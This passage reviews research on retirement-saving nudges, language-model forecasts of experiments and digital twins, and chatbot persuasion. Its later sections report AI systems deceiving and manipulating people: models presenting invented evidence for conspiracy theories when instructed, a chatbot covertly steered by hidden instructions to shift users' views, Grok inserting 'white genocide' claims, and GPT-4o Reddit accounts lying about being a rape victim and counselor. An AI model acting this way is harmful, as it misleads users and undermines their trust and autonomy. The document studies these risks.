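The gain shrank partly because employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster and caught up with much of the difference, and partly because many employees refused the automatic increases. An earlier study had found that about 85% of people accepted the increases, but it mostly counted people who had not yet opted out and whose first increase was still to come. Choi and colleagues studied a larger group of 21 firms and found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase when it came due, and 29% the third.

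Job changes reduced savings further. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years, many of them before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions. Those who left took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking and send the former employee a check.

These losses appear to be common in larger samples. Choi and colleagues cite one sample in which departing employees forfeited about 12% of their balances on average, and another in which 40% cashed out everything. If both losses affected all employees equally, they would reduce a gain of 1% of income to 0.53% of income.

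The 0.6% figure is uncertain because the sample is only nine firms and employees weren't randomly assigned to the old or new rules. Choi and colleagues also assume that people behave in every later job as they did in this one. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees accept automatic increases. Using Vanguard's rates, and assuming that none of the extra increases would have happened anyway, raises the estimate for auto-escalation from 0.2% to 0.9% of income, and for both policies together from 0.8% to 1.1%. Both estimates are still well below the early projections.

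British employees were more willing to accept increases. The minimum pension contribution rose in steps from 2% to 8% of income without a significant rise in the number opting out. But employees who opted out also gave up more money as the employer's share rose from 1% to 3%.

Choi and colleagues cite a study in which higher unsecured debt offset about 20% of the extra pension savings from automatic enrollment, although the people enrolled were less likely to get into financial distress.

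Early researchers correctly measured how many people enroll and how much they contribute at first, but they were wrong to project savings over a whole career from those numbers. Choi and colleagues see job changes as the weak point and suggest carrying an employee's contribution rate over to the next job or making it harder to withdraw money from old accounts.

### Do nudges displace stronger measures?

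Restricting withdrawals would be a rule, not a nudge. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioral scientists who long supported nudges, now think governments should focus much more on rules like this. Loewenstein worked on the gym experiment. Chater and Loewenstein's paper *The i-frame and the s-frame* contrasts policies that try to change individual behavior (the i-frame) with policies that change the system people live in (the s-frame), such as taxes and regulation. They call the results of the first kind "disappointingly modest". Their greater worry is that nudges encourage researchers and governments to treat social problems as the fault of individuals.

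Chater and Loewenstein cite surveys in which people who had heard about a nudge were less willing to support a stronger measure. In *It's On You* (2026), they add that rich and powerful interests blame individuals for social problems while lobbying against the reforms that might solve them. Nudging households to switch to green energy, they argue, doesn't cut carbon emissions and distracts from building a low-carbon economy.

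Chater and Loewenstein (2023) acknowledge in their reply to commentators that Thaler and Sunstein, among others, think these concerns are misplaced or exaggerated. One of the commentaries, *The real world of policymaking*, objects that a survey can't show what happens when governments make laws. It argues that there is no evidence that fuel economy labels have weakened support for fuel economy standards, or that warnings on cigarette packets have weakened support for cigarette taxes. It suggests that nudges more plausibly strengthen support for such policies, because they can draw politicians' attention to a problem.

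Both sides can cite American pension law. Research on defaults influenced a 2022 federal law that requires most new 401(k) plans to enroll employees automatically and raise their contributions each year, so a nudge did lead to regulation. But employees can still opt out, and a critic could reply that Congress chose the weaker measure when it could have made saving compulsory.

Neither side has good evidence about what governments would have done without nudges, because nobody can randomly assign nudges to some governments and compare the laws they pass. Duckworth and Milkman concede that many of the most effective policies, such as carbon taxes and international treaties, may be impossible to test in a megastudy. Researchers can easily randomize the messages people receive but can seldom randomize laws, so governments may end up with much better evidence about weak measures than about strong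 ones.

Compulsory saving, like safer gas, would not need people's cooperation, but people could still partly undo its effect. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that when a government forces people to put more into their pensions, they offset about 30% of the increase by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more.

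## AI forecasts of experiments compared with forecasts of individuals

A government that can't test a law in a randomised experiment has to guess its effects. Companies and nudge units have a smaller version of this problem when they have more ideas than they can test. Researchers have begun asking large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to make these predictions. The newest models forecast the average effects of experiments fairly well, but language models are much worse at predicting what one particular person will answer.

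### Asking a model for a forecast

A researcher can get a forecast by having the model play the participants. The researcher describes a person, say a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio, shows the model the message that the treatment group saw, and asks how this person would answer the survey question. The researcher does this for a whole sample, then repeats it with the control group's material. The difference between the two average answers is the forecast effect. The researcher can also give the model the plan for the experiment and ask directly how large the effect will be.

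The results of an experiment may already be in the model's training data. To rule this out, researchers test the model on results that became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. This is hard because findings often appear in seminar abstracts, slides or news stories before the paper is published.

### Seventy survey experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's cutoff. In an earlier draft with 476 effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the correlation was 0.85.

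Forecasts can correlate highly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If every forecast were double the true effect, the correlation would be 1. GPT-4's forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and someone who knows this can correct them by halving them.

GPT-4 predicted the 606 effects in 15 megastudies less well, though about as well as pooled expert forecasters did. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that correlations in the 2024 draft were also low for field experiments and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

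The megastudies are the most relevant evidence on whether forecasts can replace testing, because they compare many versions of the same measure. In the example of the health service with 100 messages about check-ups, the true effects had an SD of 1 percentage point. If forecasts and effects follow a bell curve, picking the message with the highest forecast gains 2.5 points times the correlation between forecasts and effects. The gain would be 2.1 points at a correlation of 0.85, as much as from testing all the messages on 2 million people in total, but only 0.75 points at a correlation of 0.3. The 0.85 comes from experiments on many different topics, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could rank 100 similar messages that well.

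Forecasts can also help someone choose a harmful message. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined this risk, and Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A model that will not write such posts might still rank them.

### Economics experiments from 2026

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic for numerical forecasts of experimental results. The interventions tested included AI tutoring, help for job seekers and reminders to take HIV medication. Vivalt used only papers whose results first came out in 2026, after the models' cutoffs.

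Two models wrote and checked the questions from each experiment's pre-registration, a plan that researchers file publicly in advance. They did not have the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points eight versions of a pricing scheme, taken together, would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The forecasting models had no web access, and gave both a best guess and a range of likely results.

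Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures and dropped a whole paper if any of its results had come out too soon. She then asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling none from the remaining papers but some from papers already excluded, so the question could detect leaks. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, up to half of the sample, and the forecasts for the rest still beat a simple benchmark.

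Models wrote 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the papers. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on later papers, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error 0.098. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, an error of 0.053 SD is a little under 3 percentage points. Vivalt also reports the mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight:

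| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without chance error in the experiments | People per group in an equally accurate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 | 140 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 | 0.025 | 80 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 | 60 |
| Zero | 0.040 | 0.038 | 50 |

The middle column covers the 538 questions for which Vivalt could subtract the chance error in the experiments' results. The last column is calculated from the middle one, using the fact that a simple experiment with n people in each group has a squared standard error of 2/n, in SD units. Astra's figure before rounding, 0.0145, therefore corresponds to about 140 people per group.

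### What such a forecast is worth to someone choosing a policy

A forecast as good as a trial with 280 people is useful to an official who has no trial, but it would add almost nothing to a Bing test with millions of users.

Suppose the official must choose between two school programs, and Astra forecasts that one will raise test scores by 0.20 SDs and the other by 0.05. If the forecast errors were independent and followed a bell curve with an SD of 0.12 (the square root of 0.0145), the program with the higher forecast would be better about four times in five. With forecasts of 0.10 and 0.05, it would be better about three times in five.

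Astra's errors don't follow a bell curve. If they did, a mean squared error of 0.021 would go with a median error of about 0.10, nearly twice the median Vivalt found. Most of Astra's forecasts are therefore closer than you would expect from the mean squared error, and a few are far off. The models' forecast ranges provide some warning of these large errors. For five of the six models, the results fell within the 80% range about 80% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

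The average government nudge had an effect of 0.04 SDs, smaller than Astra's median error. Astra's errors may be smaller for nudges, since their effects vary less, but using it to choose between two reminder letters without a test would be risky. It should be more useful for telling a strong program from a weak one.

An official who hopes for a rare large success could choose measures by the top of their forecast range instead of by the best guess. Depending on the model, this would replace 21% to 40% of the measures in the top tenth.

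Three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, and their plans included results from pilot studies, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions makes it look. Without those three, Astra still did better than the average of the other papers, with a mean squared error of 0.023 against 0.038. Vivalt also tried a stronger benchmark, which predicts each study's result from all the other studies of the same kind of program and outcome. This benchmark used an older collection of papers, and its error was 0.035 after an adjustment for the size of their effects. Astra's error was 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance.

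Experiments with longer plans also tended to be easier to forecast, so an official with a vague proposal should expect a worse forecast than researchers with a detailed protocol would get.

### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

Many people who use simulated participants have no real experiment to compare them with, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this is the wrong check.

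If a model overestimates everyone's support for a climate policy by 20 points, whether or not they saw a persuasive message, it still gets the message's effect exactly right. If it is 2 points too high for those who saw the message and 2 points too low for those who didn't, or the reverse, its answers look much more realistic, but its estimate of the effect is off by 4 points, which may be larger than the message's true effect.

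Li and Ji used three small AI models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about the same as those of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' predictions. Across countries, the errors for individual answers and the errors for effects had a correlation of only 0.10.

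To make the models more realistic, Li and Ji showed them answers from similar people. The simulated answers became more accurate, but the errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine cases. The largest errors were in what people did about the climate. Simulated participants apparently acted on their beliefs more consistently than real ones did. The correlation between belief in climate change and climate action was at least 0.39 in the simulations but only 0.11 among real participants.

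This objection applies to a campaign or company that checks its simulated voters against an opinion poll and then trusts them to test its advertisements, but not to the results of Ashokkumar and Vivalt, who both compared their forecasts with real effects. Li and Ji's models were much weaker than Astra, and newer ones may make smaller errors.

### Field experiments and groups

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, a GPT model had to pick the true conclusion over its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The model was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

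The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so repeating the question would not have corrected those errors. It did particularly poorly on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments dated from 2000 to 2024, and the model may have memorized some of the results it predicted correctly. Predicting a direction is also much easier than the task Vivalt set.

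People in groups influence one another, which might make a treatment's effect harder to predict. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate small groups discussing foreign policy. In some groups the members were equals, and in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is only weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, and the human results had been public since 2022.

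### Human forecasters

People also have some skill at forecasting experiments. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied the 100 projects on a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results. The site received 53,298 forecasts from 2020 to 2024, and 66 of the projects had results. People overestimated effects on average, as they did for the gym programs, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger.

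Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. The more confident people were, the less accurate they tended to be, whereas the models in Vivalt's test were more accurate when they gave narrower ranges. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to the best forecasters. Shrinking would also help with GPT-4's forecasts, which exaggerate effects.

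Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks instead of people, so the 2026 test doesn't show whether Astra would beat a panel of economists. GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues. In an earlier test reported by Woike, GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. Bickley notes that combined human and GPT-4 forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

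### The Fragile Families Challenge

Before language models were good enough to attempt such forecasts, a large competition called the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. Matthew Salganik, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, helped organise it and published the results with colleagues in 2020. The organisers gave 160 teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

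The best models explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only 11% compared with predicting the average for every family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best models. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method, so all the teams tended to make large errors for the same children.

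### Simulated respondents and digital twins

Polling and market research companies now offer simulated respondents in place of people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated surveys and found that they estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The simulated surveys also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a companion chapter).

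Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that AI estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on Donald Trump's approval and on voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Their employer sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but the result agrees with Pew's. Models seem to predict public opinion best on questions where poll results have already been published.

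A digital twin is a model that imitates one real person, using a long record of that person's answers. Park and colleagues built the best-known twins from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). The twins reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the twins would get 68% right.

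A model can score well at predicting individuals' answers by predicting what most people say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built AI twins of 1,784 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. A model given only 14 facts about each person, such as age and party, scored 0.746, and one given no facts about them scored 0.734. On a typical question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20.

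The twins did not predict averages very well either. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten people would have been roughly as accurate. Peng and colleagues also found the twins too rational, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise reports that twins behaved more like the rational agents of economic theory than like people.

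Some economists use the term "digital twins" for predictions of what would have happened to someone without a program. Vivalt cites a 2026 working paper by Chetty and colleagues that makes such predictions for people in job training. These predictions only have to be right on average to estimate a program's average effect.

### Why averages are easier than persons

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each person's answer to a question into the average answer and that person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, AI models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions.

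One possible excuse is that people answer at random, so nobody could do better. Ahn and colleagues checked this with a survey that had asked about 2,000 people the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They divided the variation in the deviations into three parts:

| Part of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Chance, which changes from one occasion to the next | 38.8% |
| A person's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower in general | 6.4% |
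| A person's lasting views on particular questions | 54.8% |

Most of what the twins failed to predict was therefore stable. They recovered about a third of people's general tendency but only a tenth of their views on particular questions. A model told that someone is generous, anxious and religious may still be unable to predict whether that person would trust a hiring algorithm.

The twins did better when the personal record was relevant. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered about a quarter of the lasting differences in people's views, presumably because party and ideology help predict views on policy. On 29 other questions they recovered less than 1%. Some of the missing information was in the records, since a standard regression that was also fitted to other people's answers to the same questions explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the twins.

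When predictions and answers have a correlation of 0.20, the typical error for one person is at most 2% smaller than if the forecaster had predicted the correct average for everyone. This limit hardly matters when forecasting an average effect, because individual deviations cancel out. An error shared by all the digital twins, such as excessive rationality, cancels out only if it is the same in the treatment and control groups.

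### Whether the gap is narrowing

Forecasts of average effects have improved. In the test reported by Woike, GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07 and GPT-4's at 0.89. On the same 862 economics questions, the mean squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for Astra. Most of that gain came with the models just after GPT-5.1, and later models differ little from each other.

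Predictions of individual answers have not shown the same progress. In the data from Peng's 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues found that twins based on GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations. Twins based on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Training a model further on human answers made the spread of its predictions more realistic, but the predictions matched individual people's answers less well. Morris and colleagues also report that newer models and more data did not help.

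The gap has been growing so far, although these twins used older models than Astra. Better data about each person may help more than a better model. In the repeated survey, people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their lasting views on particular questions, about six times as much as the twins did.

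## AI persuasion in the laboratory and in the field

Language models are poor at predicting what a particular person thinks, but a chatbot can ask them. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade changes opinions much more than the average government letter changes behavior. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and people approached by a campaign or company may not agree to one.

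### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest study so far, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and a team from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had 19 language models argue with British participants about hundreds of political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that more than 42,000 people took part and that a conversation moved their opinions by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model, which implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points.

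The team also found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to a participant's attitudes and demographics added little.

A study in *Nature* the same year tested the method during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates, chosen at random. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. The chatbots again seemed to persuade people mostly through facts and evidence.

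### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues next compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

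The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
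| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them.

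The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, it tied with the coached champion debaters, with a 95% range of about 1.7 points either way. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word counts did, but nobody varied it separately from length and speed, so these results don't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion.

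Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might help. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, the chatbot can try dozens of arguments in a quarter of an hour instead of predicting which one will work, much as a company tests 100 messages to find the best.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. A small bonus is easy to give away, so this doesn't show that an AI would raise three times as much in door-to-door fundraising.

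Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore gain far more from conversations in the last weeks before a vote than from the same ones a year earlier.

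Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

### True and false claims

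If persuasion depends on the number of claims and not on their accuracy, a chatbot should be able to spread false beliefs as well as correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a scale of 0 to 100:

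| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o presented invented evidence for this, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered this to 10%.

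Corrections also worked well on average, leaving people slightly more sceptical than at the start. But they came immediately and from the same source as the false claims, and a campaign that spread falsehoods would not then correct them.

Telling a model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against them. Some persuasive power remained because a model can mislead people with true but selective facts. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase belief. AI companies can therefore limit this use of their models, though three of the four leading models tested in early 2026 still complied with instructions to promote the theories.

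People were more careful about what they would say in public. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, although private belief rose by more than 20 points on the belief scale.

### Does it help to know the person?

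Fears of personalised political persuasion grew after newspapers reported in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Early experiments on microtargeting, the fitting of messages to small groups or individuals, gave these fears limited support. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and call the effects modest. In the 2023 study, even randomly chosen messages moved opinions on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, but opinions on an immigration policy moved clearly only when the messages were targeted.

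Those studies tested single messages. The *Science* study tested personalisation in conversations, where a chatbot might make better use of personal data, and again found that it added little. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, expects generative AI to make highly personalised messages more realistic for companies. He may well be right, since AI can write a million versions of a message at little cost, but tailoring messages more cheaply doesn't necessarily make them more persuasive.

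The gain from tailoring arguments to each person may be small because people's responses are hard to predict. Suppose a chatbot can choose among ten arguments that each move opinion by 10 points on average, with an SD of 3 points across people. With perfect predictions of each person's responses, it could always pick the best of the ten and gain another 4.6 points on average. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's real responses, the same as between the digital twins' answers and those of the people they imitated, it would gain 0.9 points.

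If changes in opinion had an SD of 20 points, an experiment would also need about 8,000 people in each group to detect a gain that small reliably. The correlation might well be below 0.20, too, because no one can directly observe an argument's effect on one person, so there is no record of such effects to train a model on.

People also reveal some of the most useful personal information during a conversation, without any data collection. If someone objects that a policy costs too much, the chatbot can address that objection next. This may partly explain why conversations persuade more than written messages, although conversations also contain more facts.

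Personal data could instead help a campaign decide whom to talk to. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how easily each participant could be persuaded. In the most persuadable quarter, belief in a theory was 39 points higher after arguments for it than after arguments against it, compared with 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

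But political identity, age, race and religiosity, which campaigns often know, did not reliably predict who would change their mind. Trust in AI is harder for campaigns to find out. The participants had all picked a theory they were unsure about, so political identity might matter more on a partisan question.

Campaigns are already collecting more personal data through chatbots. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style, text thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants from a representative. A campaign could use these answers to improve its message for everyone, even if they never help persuade the people who gave them.

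### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade people without texting them, by quietly instructing the chatbot to favor one side. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a subtler attempt could achieve.

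Researchers built a chatbot service that resembled ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by the 1,422 people in the stealth group had secret instructions to argue against their views on a universal basic income. The other two groups used an unmodified version. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical laboratory experiment.

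The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, but participants chose the topics. The stealth instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already close to jobs, money, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because those subjects come up often and few Americans have firm views on the policy.

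Even so, the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
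|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SDs | 0.36 SDs |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The voting figures are hypothetical. Velez and colleagues counted people who supported the payment as voting for it and everyone else as voting against.

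Limited reach explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who met at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SDs on the people the arguments reached. This is a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so the remaining factor of five has some other cause.

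The most obvious explanation is that the messages were weak. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one, and the person was usually thinking about something else. Repeating the message did not seem to help. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

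Timing also made the comparison less even, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while a stealth message could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for such a message within the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.10 SDs, three times the overall figure. Those people were not a random group, so this result is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it after seeing how small the stealth effect was, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect of 0.36 SDs would have lasted.

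An earlier test on the same platform suggests that openness did not make the difference, because hidden instructions worked much better when people discussed the subject at length. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favorably to some of them. The opinions of this group moved by 0.17 SDs compared with those of participants who got a balanced account, and 0.10 SDs remained three weeks later.

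The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SDs less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not detectably use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it. A company that used its chatbot to persuade more aggressively would presumably gain more influence per user but lose more users.

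The chatbot argued against each person's existing view. This method measures how far people can be moved, but it would be useless to a company that wanted more support for basic income. Such a company would argue for basic income with everyone, without needing to know their opinions, and those who already agreed would have little room to move.

### Attention as the bottleneck

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure". Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, since anyone who wants to persuade people must first get their attention. The best evidence for this view comes from attempts to get that attention.

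According to Tadepalli, one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections found that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters, that would mean 1,700 replies and at most 340 conversations of an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied shifted their views as much as the people in the overt conversation about basic income, support among all 100,000 would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

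Offering people money doesn't easily solve the problem of reaching them. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters with an offer of payment, and 4,423 signed up, about one in 1,100. The study asked for months of participation, though, and many people probably never opened the email. AI makes the conversations almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

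Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. They also did about four points worse than the polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because AI-generated ads can't answer objections. Election results and polling errors also have many causes, so an effect of a point or so could easily have gone unnoticed, and the results are evidence only against a large effect.

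People who take the laboratory results more seriously can reply that many voters now go to chatbots themselves, so the chatbots don't have to win their attention. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans are asking AI for election information, and that chatbots have recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

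Velez and colleagues answer that such conversations are rare. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. On their own platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. That 0.74% amounts to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, so almost half of the participants could have had one. The real share was probably much lower, because people interested in politics are likely to have had several. Velez and colleagues add that those people tend to have the firmest opinions.

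In an unauthorised experiment, researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of users. The accounts also lied freely, including by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The researchers scrapped the study after a public outcry.

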